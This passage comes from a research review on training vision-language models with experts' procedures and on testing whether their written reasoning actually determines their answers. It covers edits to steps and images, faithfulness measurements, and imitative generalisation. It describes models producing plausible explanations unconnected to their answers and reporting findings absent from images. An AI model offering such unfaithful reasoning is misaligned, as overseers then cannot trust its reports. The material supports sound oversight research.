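The model did learn to predict gaze. Its predicted positions correlated with the radiologists' at about 0.63 both horizontally and vertically. An ordinary Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on the same kind of boxes, reached 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically. Gaze-X also answered 65.1% of a set of questions about X-rays correctly, more than any other model in the comparison, including some that were far larger.

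Lee and colleagues removed each of the three gaze tasks in turn. Every removal made the model's reports less accurate, and the two tasks that involve sequence mattered most. They take this as evidence that learning the order of inspection helps.

The benefit may come from the radiologists' inspection order, but each box also links a phrase to part of the image, which would help the model even if radiologists looked in no particular order. A better control would keep all three tasks but put the boxes in a random order or take them from a different patient's X-ray. If the model did just as well, the benefit would have come from something other than the inspection order.

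It is also unclear how much the recordings reflect a shared procedure. Lee and colleagues describe radiologists as following a fixed order that starts with the airways, but the correlations between the radiologists' gaze paths were only 0.55 and 0.58. Blurred maps of their attention were more than 90% similar on average, but some similarity is expected because anyone reading a chest X-ray spends most of the time on the lungs and heart.

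A larger difficulty is that the recordings keep only the two and a half seconds before each spoken finding. These show what a radiologist looks at while preparing to describe the finding, perhaps well after noticing it. They leave out the silent inspection of areas that turned out to be normal, which a search pattern is supposed to guarantee. Lee and colleagues expect Gaze-X to encourage complete inspection, but a model can't learn this from recordings that keep only the abnormal places. They have not yet measured whether Gaze-X helps radiologists miss fewer abnormalities.

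### Choosing which expert accounts to use

Each source preserves a different part of the expert's work, and the amount available varies enormously.

| Source | When someone produces it | What it tends to leave out | Amount used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reports | After the expert has decided | Normal findings, and whatever first drew the expert's attention | 59,000 worked examples |
| Gaze recordings | While the expert looks and dictates | What the expert saw there, and why it mattered | 3,032 recordings |
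| Textbook explanations | For teaching, away from any new case | Doubtful and untypical cases | 220 cases, expanded to 2,020 examples |
| Rationales from a model that knows the answer | After the diagnosis is settled | Evidence against the diagnosis | Text for about 211,000 images |

Reports are a reasonable choice if the model is meant to state findings that a doctor can check. They are a poor record of how radiologists recognise disease, because radiologists write them to inform a colleague. Gaze is closer in time to the act of recognition, but it is hard to interpret by itself. A radiologist may look at a spot because it is suspicious, it is a useful comparison with the other lung, or the next thing to describe is beside it. Experts also notice some abnormalities in their peripheral vision before looking at them directly.

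New rationales from experts could avoid some of these problems, but experts can't always explain their own judgments, and their time is expensive. Ru and colleagues had two dermatologists revise texts line by line for only 900 images, all of them for testing.

The timing of an expert's account probably matters as much as the choice of expert. A developer could show an expert the image without the diagnosis and ask for a first impression. Before giving a final answer, the expert would list the features that support that impression, those that count against it, and those they looked for and didn't find. Careful birdwatchers record rare sightings in a similar way. Cases where the expert changed their mind would be especially valuable, because the features demonstrably affected the answer in those cases.

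The training text could keep the expert's order, with the model writing a provisional name, then the features, then its final answer. The features would come too late to influence the provisional name, but they could still change the final answer. If the developer moved the provisional name to the end to make the reasoning look more orderly, the text would misrepresent how the expert worked.

A simple check would catch many bad examples from any source. The developer gives another expert only the steps, without the image or the answer, and asks which answer the steps support. In the X-ray example, the steps rejected four of the five findings, so no one reading only those steps would recover all five. The check tests only whether the steps support the answer, so the developer still has to compare the steps with the image to see whether they are true.

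### When no expert can write the procedure

Sometimes no expert can describe the procedure. The people who recognise something may be unable to name their cues even after careful interviews, or a model may have learned from more data than anyone could study. For these cases, AI safety researchers have proposed *imitative generalisation*, in which a computer searches for instructions that people find plausible and that let them label known examples correctly.

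Suppose we have photographs of dogs with breed labels, and helpers who know what a dog is but can't tell the breeds apart. Every husky in the labelled set is standing on snow. We also have unlabelled photographs, in which some huskies are on grass. A model trained in the ordinary way might learn to answer "husky" whenever the lower half of the photograph is white, which works perfectly on the labelled photographs but fails on the unlabelled ones.

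Call a set of instructions z, the labelled photographs D, and each photograph and its label x and y. The method looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over every (x, y) in D

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before they see the labels. P(y | x, z) is the probability people assign to the correct label when they look at the photograph and follow the instructions. The instructions "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any dog in a picture with a white lower half" may fit the labelled photographs equally well, but the first scores higher because people find it far more plausible.

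People couldn't rate millions of candidate instructions, so one model learns to predict their plausibility ratings and another learns to predict how people would label photographs using given instructions. As the search moves to new kinds of instructions, people rate some of those too, which keeps the predictions accurate. People then use the best instructions from the search to label a sample of the new photographs. A final model learns from these labels and labels the rest. It doesn't have to extend a rule from snowy pictures to grassy ones, because people already made that judgment when they labeled the sample.

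A model fine-tuned on written steps can learn to produce a correct answer and a pleasant explanation that has nothing to do with the answer. In imitative generalisation, by contrast, the instructions score well only if *people* can use them to reach the right labels, so they have to contain the useful information.

The formula can still favour a convenient shortcut over a more plausible instruction. Suppose people consider the snow rule a thousand times less plausible than the description of the dog, which gives the description a lead of 6.9 in the formula. But snow is easy to see, while some of the dogs are small or half hidden, so people might give the correct label an average probability of 0.95 with the snow rule and 0.90 with the description. Each photograph then adds about 0.054 in favour of the snow rule, so it has the higher score after about 128 photographs. People's sense of what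 is plausible decides the result only when the rival instructions fit the data about equally well, or when people find the shortcut almost impossible to believe.

The proposal has other difficulties, and its advocates describe it as a research direction with serious open questions:

- People are poor at judging how plausible a long list of connected claims is, and useful instructions may contain thousands of them.
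- Searching through all possible texts is very hard.
- Words may be a bad medium for the knowledge. Explaining a breed in writing is probably harder than showing someone a few pictures, as the aircraft instructors found with shapes that had no names.

One suggested remedy for the last problem is to include a neural network in the instructions, with notes on what its parts detect. People could then rely on a part labelled "pointed ears" without a description of every edge and shadow. However, the notes could be wrong. A part that detects snow would do just as well on the labelled photographs if it were mislabelled "husky", so people would have to notice that it responds even when there are no ears, tail or fur.

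The birdwatching experiments come close to testing one part of this idea. *SCOUT* showed with two warblers that people can learn a distinction that a model found, at least when someone can point to it on a bird. But those experiments didn't ask people to reject an implausible cue, such as the branch the bird was sitting on, and people would have to do that for the method to work for the huskies.

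## Comparing step-by-step models with models that answer directly

Skin-R1's developers didn't train a copy of the skin-disease model without the written explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. To learn whether an expert's procedure makes a model more accurate, an overseer needs to compare that model with one that learned to answer directly. Researchers who have tried this on images have reached conflicting conclusions.

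### How to make the comparison fair

Suppose a developer wants a model that names aircraft. The developer takes two copies of one base model and trains both on the same labelled photographs. One copy learns to write out the features and then the name, and the other learns to write only the name. The developer keeps 40% of the aircraft types out of training, then tests both copies on new photographs of the familiar types and on the types they never trained on. (The base model has probably read about most of these aircraft already, so "unfamiliar" only means absent from the fine-tuning.)

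It helps to train a third copy that writes the name first and the features afterwards. If the third copy does as well as the step-by-step copy, the benefit came from training on the text rather than from working through the features before answering.

The two main copies also need equal compute, which is harder to arrange than equal data because written steps take time to generate. In one experiment described below, reinforcement learning took 1,587 minutes with written thinking and 94 minutes without. A developer can first match the number of examples, then repeat the comparison and give the direct model the extra time.

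Each copy also needs suitable training settings. Zhu, Su and Liu trained a direct model in two ways. It scored 80.2% when they trained a small set of added parameters and 55.6% when they adjusted all the parameters. Their step-by-step model scored 72.0%, so it would have looked much better than direct answering if they had tried only the second way.

Finally, each copy should answer in the way it was trained to. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason before classifying documents and became less accurate when the researchers disabled the reasoning. This shows that the model had come to depend on the reasoning, but a model trained to answer directly might have done just as well.

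Average accuracy can hide a lot of disagreement between two ways of answering. *Think or Not?* (2025) reports that, in one test, a small model was right both with and without thinking 52.1% of the time, and was right only without thinking 14.5% of the time. An overseer should therefore compare the step-by-step and direct-answer copies image by image. If exactly one copy is right on 200 of 1,000 test images, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly three percentage points in accuracy.

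### Describing a face can make it harder to recognise

An experiment on eyewitness memory gives a reason to suspect that written steps could do harm. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others did an unrelated writing task. Those who described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up, an effect psychologists call *verbal overshadowing*.

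The original experiments were small, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated them in many laboratories. In the first round, they accidentally reversed two tasks, so participants described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later. Across 31 laboratories, describing him lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. In the second round, participants waited 20 minutes, described him, and saw the line-up immediately. Across 22 laboratories, describing him lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points, and every laboratory found a drop.

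The effect is real but depends heavily on timing. It may also be partly due to caution. When people who had described the robber made a mistake, they were less likely than the others to pick an innocent person and more likely to say the robber wasn't there. Because he was in every line-up, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect is poorer recognition and how much is greater reluctance to choose.

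Describing something in words doesn't always make it harder to recognize. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) describes an experiment in which people tasted a wine, described it or did something else, and then tried to identify it among others. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in regular drinkers with no training. Trained experts had the vocabulary for what they tasted, and people who didn't drink wine had noticed little that they couldn't describe. In a later experiment, describing a mushroom impaired recognition after purely perceptual training, but improved it after training in concepts that people could put into words.

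These results suggest that describing something is most harmful when people see details they can't put into words, as with the aircraft shapes that had no names. But an eyewitness has to remember the face, while a model still has the image available as it writes. The evidence of harm is weak when people can see both of the faces they are comparing. *Let's talk about faces* reports that people became slightly worse at matching faces side by side after describing other faces aloud, but they may just have been tired.

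### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used findings like these to predict where a chain of thought would make AI models perform worse. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words, and gave each to several models with and without an instruction to reason first. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

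| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters follows hidden rules | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Finding the same person among five faces | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Spotting a logical contradiction (largest set) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments (easiest set) | 80% | 87% |

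In the letter task, the model saw 15 strings that followed the rules and judged whether a new one did too. Eight models could answer either directly or with a chain of thought. Seven of them did worse with a chain of thought, and the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed. The best-known figure from Liu and colleagues' study is a drop of 36.3 points between GPT-4o answering directly and OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points is better evidence of the effect of a chain of thought, because it compares the same model answering both ways.

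All six models did worse on faces when they reasoned before answering, although one of the drops could easily be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by far the most accurate, fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%.

In the labelling task, models learned which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to. One feature predicted the right group for eight of them, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got all ten right by the second or third pass through the list. With a chain of thought, it kept applying the rule based on that one feature and stayed at about eight. Its accuracy no longer fell when the researchers firmly told it to match the licence plates, so the problem was what it reasoned about rather than writing out its reasoning.

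Liu and colleagues think the other three tasks differed because models don't share the human limitations involved:

- The people in the logic experiment had no training in logic, while models have read a great deal of it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B gained most from reasoning, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had been better without it, mostly lost accuracy.
- People judge tilted cups better when they imagine tilting them. Models probably have no such sense of movement to lose, and none of them changed significantly.
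- People choosing an apartment had to remember dozens of facts that they had seen only briefly. Models could reread every fact and add up the points. Most gained, but Llama often failed to give any answer after reasoning.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the changes they had to make to the tasks to suit models could also explain the differences. They picked tasks on which they had reason to expect reasoning to do harm, so the three losses out of six can't be used to estimate how often it does.

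The experiment tested how an instruction affects models that were already trained. A model that has learned an expert's procedure might write more useful steps, so we also need to look at training.

### The cost of thinking

In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) tested MLLMs (language models that also accept images) on tasks much closer to a birdwatcher's. The models had to name types of aircraft, flowers, cars and pets, with no list of options.

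The first five models tested had no special training for the task. Asking for reasoning lowered each model's average accuracy by two to six points, but raised accuracy on pets for all five by two to ten points.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with two billion parameters, on four images of each class. One version learned only the names, and the other learned reasoning written by GPT-4o followed by the name.

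| Collection | Name only | Reasoning, then name |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Flowers | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cars | 80.0% | 52.3% |
| Pets | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Average | 80.2% | 72.0% |

Most of the gap comes from cars. Without them, it shrinks from 8.2 points to 1.6. The car labels are unusually detailed, such as "2007 Dodge Dakota Club Cab", and the researchers note that strict matching counts "Dodge Dakota" as wrong. So the reasoning model may have recognised the car but lost points by leaving out part of the name. Reading its wrong answers would show whether this happened.

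Zhu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only the format and the right name, the model's reasoning got shorter during training. They then added a reward for keeping the reasoning within a set length, and accuracy fell as they raised that length from 0–20 characters to 60–80. They call this the "cost of thinking" and conclude that length is the key factor.

But 80 characters is only about a dozen words, enough to list a few features but hardly enough to compare two similar aircraft. The length reward also went to any text of the right length, useful or not. So the experiment shows that making a small model write more doesn't help it, but doesn't test whether a longer procedure with useful content would.

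Their remedy, ReFine-RFT, rewards the model for keeping its reasoning to ten characters or fewer. It also gives partial credit for nearly correct names, based on another model's grade and on how close each name is in meaning to the correct one. Because one kind of reward can outweigh the others when they are added together, the training program scales each kind separately before adding them, as ChestX-Reasoner's training did with the total.

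ReFine-RFT averaged 86.5%, compared with 82.9% for an earlier method that let the model reason freely. A version of ReFine-RFT prompted to answer directly scored 85.2%. Zhu and colleagues label the 86.5% version "CoT", for chain of thought, but ten characters leave room for only a word or two, so its 1.3-point lead over the direct-answer version is not evidence that written steps help.

### Reinforcement learning with and without thinking

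Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) came closest to the comparison an overseer needs in *To Think or Not To Think*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of the same models with the same data and settings. One copy had to reason in writing before answering. Another earned a reward only if its whole output was exactly the right answer, which left no room for written reasoning. A third gave its answer first and then a short explanation.

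| Task and model size | Thinks first | Answers, then explains | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 image collections, 2 billion parameters | 81.3% | not given | 84.4% |
| 4 image collections, 7 billion | 77.3% | 80.9% | 81.9% |
| Spatial questions, 2 billion | 70.4% | 73.7% | 76.8% |
| Spatial questions, 7 billion | 80.4% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Visual maths, 2 billion | 44.9% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
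| Visual maths, 7 billion | 64.6% | 62.0% | 59.1% |

The models had to pick a name from a list for each image in 11 collections. The smaller direct model did better than the step-by-step model on nine collections, tied on aircraft and did slightly worse on pets. It trained in 94 minutes, compared with 1,587 for the step-by-step model, so extra compute can't explain its lead.

The copy that gave its explanation after the answer usually did better than the one that gave its reasoning first, except in maths with the larger model. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning before the answer slows learning. They also found that the smaller model's reasoning was mostly trivial and contributed little to its answers.

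In maths, the larger model gained 5.5 points from thinking first, while the smaller one lost 3.9. Thinking helped the smaller model only on problems that need a lot of calculation. Written steps may help when a model can't reach the answer in one go and is good enough to write useful steps. A model may be able to name a flower without them, and a very small model may not be able to write useful ones.

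Li and colleagues also let models choose whether to reason step by step. Each model settled on one approach for a whole task instead of deciding case by case. In maths, the smaller model stopped reasoning step by step and the larger one always did it, which was roughly the better choice for each.

### Fine-R1's four-part procedure

*Fine-R1* (He, Geng and Peng, 2026) reports large gains from a chain of thought on the same kind of images. The model follows a fixed procedure: it describes the image, lists the most likely candidates, compares them and gives a name. This resembles how a birdwatcher checks a first impression.

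A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote the training examples from images and their correct names. He and colleagues kept only the examples whose reasoning listed the correct name as a candidate and ended with it. They used the remaining 404 examples to fine-tune smaller models from the same family.

They then used reinforcement learning with three photographs at a time: the one to identify, another of the same class, and one of the class that looks most similar. Training encourages the model to respond differently to the lookalike. For example, suppose a response naming the Acadian Flycatcher has a probability of 0.020 given a photograph of that bird and 0.019 given one of a Least Flycatcher. The response hardly depends on which bird is in the photograph, so training pushes the two probabilities apart. Aircraft instructors showed confusable aircraft side by side for a similar reason.

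He and colleagues trained on 60% of the classes in six collections, using four images per class, and kept the other classes for testing. The table shows how well versions of the three-billion-parameter model picked the right name from a list.

| Training | Familiar classes | Unfamiliar classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 81.4% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, thinking first | 71.5% | 71.1% |
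| Reinforcement learning, answering directly | 80.9% | 71.4% |
| Fine-R1 | 89.0% | 81.4% |

The gain on unfamiliar classes is the most impressive result, because ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at them. To explain the gain, He and colleagues examined the model's internal representations of the images and found them about as useful for telling birds apart as before. Its knowledge of how species are related did not seem to have improved either. They conclude that Fine-R1 makes better use of knowledge the model already had.

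### Why the studies disagree

Fine-R1's own comparison supports Li and colleagues' claim that a small model trained with plain reinforcement learning does better on familiar classes when it answers directly. The remaining disagreement is about whether good worked examples and training on lookalikes change this.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Fine-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | Mainly Qwen2-VL, 2 and 7 billion | Mainly Qwen2.5-VL, 3 and 7 billion |
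| Who wrote the steps used in training | GPT-4o, or the model itself | The model itself | A larger Qwen model, then the model itself |
| Content of the steps | No fixed procedure | No fixed procedure | Features, candidates, comparison, name |
| Direct model with otherwise matching training | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is the main weakness of Fine-R1. None of the versions in its comparisons learned only the names and then had the same training on lookalikes. The training on lookalikes probably isn't the main cause of the gain, though, because fine-tuning on the 404 examples accounted for 13.3 of the 16.4 points the model gained when it had to name things without a list.

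But those examples may have taught the model how specific an answer should be. The untrained model picked the right breed from a list for 83% of the familiar pets, yet when it had to name the breed without a list, it scored only 26 out of 100, while Fine-R1 scored 82. An answer such as "dog" scores zero on that scale. A model that already knew the breeds could therefore gain a lot just by learning to answer with a breed, and 404 images labelled only with names might have taught it to do that. This can't explain the gains when the model chose from a list, which were smaller but still large.

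The scoring may also have favoured Fine-R1. He and colleagues count a response as correct if the right name appears in the model's output. If that output includes the reasoning, a model that lists several candidates gets several chances to be marked correct. An overseer should score only the final answer.

If the gain is real, the most likely reason is the content of the steps. Having a stronger model write them isn't enough, since GPT-4o wrote the reasoning that failed to help Zhu and colleagues' model. Fine-R1's steps name the classes the model might confuse and compare them, so the model can use what it has read about each one. This explanation would fit the mushroom experiment, in which describing helped people who had learned suitable concepts. It would also fit GPT-4o's recovery when it was told to use the licence plates. It might also explain why reasoning helped untrained models with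 pets, since people have written a lot about dog and cat breeds.

Testing this would take three more copies of Fine-R1's base model. One would be trained on the 404 images with names only, the second with the full four-part text, and the third with text that describes the features but never compares candidates. All three would then get the same training on lookalikes. If the content of the text matters, the copy trained with the full text should beat the other two, especially on unfamiliar classes.

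### Do the results hold for newer models?

We can't tell from these experiments whether the most capable current models lose accuracy by reasoning about images. Liu and colleagues used models from 2024. The models trained in the other three studies had at most about eight billion parameters, and Li and colleagues say their findings remain unverified for larger models.

On the four image collections that Li and colleagues tested at both model sizes, the direct model led the step-by-step model by 7.4 points with two billion parameters and by 4.6 with seven billion. This trend slightly favours written steps, but two sizes are too few to predict whether or where the lead would disappear.

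Later work has not settled on one approach. He, Tan and Peng (2026) come from the group that built Fine-R1, but in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* they trained their models to answer directly by default. With this training alone, one of those models, the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, improved its accuracy in naming animal species only from 27.9% to 29.3%. *ThinkWise* (2026) teaches models when to think, using problems in visual maths, science and charts.

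An overseer can't compare some newer models' answers with and without reasoning. Liu and colleagues couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, and one of the models Zhu and colleagues tested wrote out its reasoning even when told to give only the answer. An overseer who can train copies of a model should repeat the comparison whenever the base model changes, since one Qwen2-VL model did worse at maths when it reasoned first, while a larger one did better.

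## Testing whether the written steps determine the answer

Fine-R1 names birds and dogs more accurately than the model it came from, but this doesn't show that its written comparisons produce the names. The model may recognise a bird at once and write a comparison only because its training examples contained them. To find out, an overseer has to change the steps or the image and check whether the answer changes.

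An overseer may want to know whether the model's written steps are correct, whether the answer depends on them, or whether a reader can use them to predict what it will do. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. Suppose a model examines a magnified image of a dark spot on the skin, writes that it has a blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks, and answers "melanoma".

The model's written steps may be wrong, for example if the "veil" it reports is only a reflection from the lens. If it answers "melanoma" because it reported a veil, its answer still depends on its steps, and a reader who knows the checklist can predict how it will treat the next lesion.

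Another model may report both features correctly, but it recognised the melanoma from the whole image and would have given the same answer whatever it wrote. A reader can still predict its answers from these features, because the model reports them whenever it recognises a melanoma.

A third model may report real features but use them in a way that nobody would guess. For example, it might answer "melanoma" after writing "streaks" and "benign" after writing "lines". A dermatologist treats the two words as equivalent, so the steps won't help them predict the answer.

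Checking whether steps are correct means comparing each claim with the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, describe a medical model, MedGemma, that reported a "pearly or waxy" lesion in a photograph that showed nothing of the kind. When they covered the lesions in 200 pictures, the model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them. When they told it to describe what it could see before deciding, it gave a diagnosis for only 28%. Asking for a description can make a model rely more on the image, but it doesn't guarantee that the description is true.

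### Editing the steps and the image

Four tests help show whether the answer depends on the written steps. In the first three, the overseer edits the model's text and lets it continue from there.

1. Delete a step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, but it may also have had enough support from the other steps or looked at the image again.
2. Replace a finding with its opposite, such as "veil present" with "no veil". This is a stronger test because the new text implies a particular answer, so the overseer can count switches to that answer and ignore random changes.
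3. Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer after the first line, then after the second, and so on. If the model gives its final answer before it has mentioned any features, it didn't need the later lines.
4. Alter the image and keep the text. The overseer retouches the image to remove the veil but leaves the line that reports it, which shows whether the model follows the image or its own words when they conflict.

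Each test also needs a control edit that should not change the answer. For text, the overseer can reword a line without changing its meaning. For images, they can retouch a patch of the same size that contains no important feature.

### An example with 100 lesions

Suppose four models use the original seven-point checklist, in which a veil scores two points, irregular streaks score one, and a total of three suggests melanoma. For each model, the overseer collects 100 images for which the model reported only those two features and answered "melanoma". Without the veil, the total would be one, so the answer should be "benign". When the overseer deletes the veil from the text, they also delete the total, so the model has to add up the points again. The table shows how many answers switch to "benign", using invented numbers.

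| Edit | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the veil line (control) | 3 | 2 | 38 | 1 |
| Delete the veil line | 55 | 4 | 41 | 2 |
| Replace it with "no veil" | 82 | 5 | 43 | 3 |
| Ask for the answer before the veil line | 60 | 3 | 40 | 2 |
| Remove the veil from the image, keep the text | 9 | 64 | 42 | 4 |
| Retouch another patch, keep the text (control) | 3 | 4 | 39 | 2 |

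Model A usually follows its written finding, even when the image no longer supports it. The steps an overseer reads therefore affect its answer, but a false line could also mislead the model. In 40 cases it answers "melanoma" before reaching the veil line, so it didn't need that line. It might still follow the line if the overseer reversed it, so the replacement test alone would exaggerate how often the step matters in ordinary use, when the text and the image usually agree.

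Model B follows the image and ignores its own text. Its steps may be accurate, but they are only commentary.

Model C changes its answer almost as often after the control edits as after the other edits, so its 43 switches mostly show that the model is unstable. Without the controls, the switches would look like moderate dependence on the steps.

Model D answers "melanoma" whatever happens to the veil. It may give that answer for every lesion, or rely on something it never mentions. For example, surgeons' ink marks raised the melanoma scores of a certified skin-lesion classifier and cut its specificity from 84% to 46% (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*). The overseer should next test Model D on benign lesions, with and without ink marks.

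### Results from medical models

The closest real experiment found a pattern like Model A's. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two medical models, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med, on questions about X-rays and scans. They used GPT-4o-mini to change one detail in each model's reasoning and work out which answer the new text implied. The table shows how often the models switched to that answer on questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no.

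| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Size | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning changed only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so rewording alone doesn't explain the effect of the other edits. But the answers often stayed the same when the reasoning was edited to switch left and right, which the overall figure doesn't show. A mistake about the side could lead a surgeon to operate in the wrong place. The results for side come from only 29 questions for one model and 38 for the other.

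How the researchers inserted the text also mattered. When they presented the same edited reasoning as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time and MedGemma 55.9%. Anyone who reports such a test should therefore say how they inserted the edit. Both models are small, LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words, and no medical expert checked GPT-4o-mini's judgment of which answer each edit implied.

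Commercial models often fail the corresponding test on images. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used an editing program to paint plausible tissue over 219 lesions. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image. Nine commercial models reported 83% to 89% of the original lesions, but also 41% to 62% of the erased ones. Some erasures may have left traces, but the models still reported 43% of the findings on 20 images where specialists had accepted the erasure.

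This experiment shows that a correct answer about a visible lesion may be based on something else in the image. It doesn't test written steps, because the models gave only short answers. Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. However, it did no better than the original model on unedited pairs of images from the same colonoscopy. Passing a test with edited images may therefore show only that a model has learned to handle edited images.

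Editing a single feature is harder than erasing a whole lesion. Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with a separate control for each feature on the seven-point checklist. When they increased irregular pigmentation, a separate model that scored the images measured a larger change in the blue-whitish veil than in the pigmentation. An overseer who used such an edit could easily blame the wrong feature. To check their method, Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers to detect one known feature and tested whether the edits would identify it. The edits did so for all 16 classifiers whose training images had been matched on the other features, but an earlier test on a veil classifier trained without this matching had failed. The overseer in the example with 100 lesions could similarly test the retouching on a classifier trained only to detect veils.

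Another approach is to check whether a model's explanation mentions whatever affected its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one object at a time from everyday photographs. For eight models, the researchers measured the correlation between how much the answer probabilities changed and whether the explanation mentioned the object. With a chain of thought, the correlation averaged 0.20 on one collection of photographs and 0.13 on another, compared with 0.30 and 0.26 when the models wrote their explanations after answering.

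The later explanations may have done better because a model that has already answered can more easily pick out an object that supports its choice. They can't have influenced the answer, but this test measures whether the text names the right evidence. The same researchers ran 500 photographs through the editor without removing anything. One model, using a chain of thought, changed its top answer for 8.0% of them, compared with 13.8% when the editor removed the object. More than half the apparent effect could therefore have come from the editing itself.

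### Learning the form of reasoning without its content

A model can learn to write convincing steps from training examples whose content is wrong. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long maths solutions written by another model. They then trained fresh copies on damaged versions of the solutions and compared average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

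| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All the digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All the steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All the steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |

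The model kept 7.5 of the 9.6 points it had gained from correct solutions when half the digits in the training text were replaced, even though the text must then have been full of false sums. Shuffling all the steps removed the entire gain. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the content of each step. Content still matters, because accuracy collapsed when every digit was random.

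The smaller differences are uncertain. One of the four collections has only 30 problems, and three of those problems account for most of the drop from 66.3% to 63.1%.

A likely explanation for these results is that the original model could already do arithmetic, so it didn't need to learn sums from the examples but could learn when to check its work or try another method. It could also learn to imitate the wording of reasoning without any benefit. After training on text with two-thirds of the steps deleted, it used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before and was less accurate. A model trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively", although it had not yet tried anything.

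Fine-tuning a model to imitate a procedure can mislead its developer. For example, a model could learn the order and vocabulary of a skin-cancer checklist from examples with false findings, much as a student can copy a radiologist's search habits without the knowledge behind them. If the model's diagnoses were still accurate, the developer might wrongly conclude that it had learned to see the features on the checklist.

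False findings could also do more harm in skin images than false sums did in maths, because the original model may not recognise a veil well enough to ignore a wrong label. A developer could test this by training one copy of the model on correct findings and another on findings taken from a different lesion with the same diagnosis. If both copies diagnosed equally well, the findings probably contributed little to the diagnosis. The developer would still have to check which copy described new lesions more accurately.

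### Larger models and their own steps

In one kind of task, larger models depend on their written steps more than smaller ones. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had 25 models track four letters in four boxes while the letters swapped places. The models wrote down the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue.

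The smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the false arrangement to its logical answer 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the largest (14 billion). Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same trend. No model returned to the correct sequence more than 6% of the time.

Small models might fail to follow an edit because they are bad at the task. To check this, Xin looked separately at problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edited point. On these problems, the smallest Qwen3 models followed the edit 39% to 44% of the time, still far less than the largest. But ability explains much of the trend, since across all 25 models the share of edits followed had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy at tracking the letters.

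Lanham and colleagues had earlier found that larger models often depend less on their steps. Xin's explanation is that a model can ignore its steps when it can solve the problem without them. In the box task, capable models that had to answer directly did no better than chance once there were four or more swaps, so they needed to write the steps down.

Naming a bird or a skin lesion is different, because models can often do it as well or better without written steps. Xin's result therefore gives little reason to expect a large model to depend on the features it lists. It might depend on them more when it has to calculate something, such as a dermoscopic score. Xin tested only one task, used no model above 14 billion parameters, and turned off Qwen3's extended thinking mode.

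### When fine-tuning removes the steps

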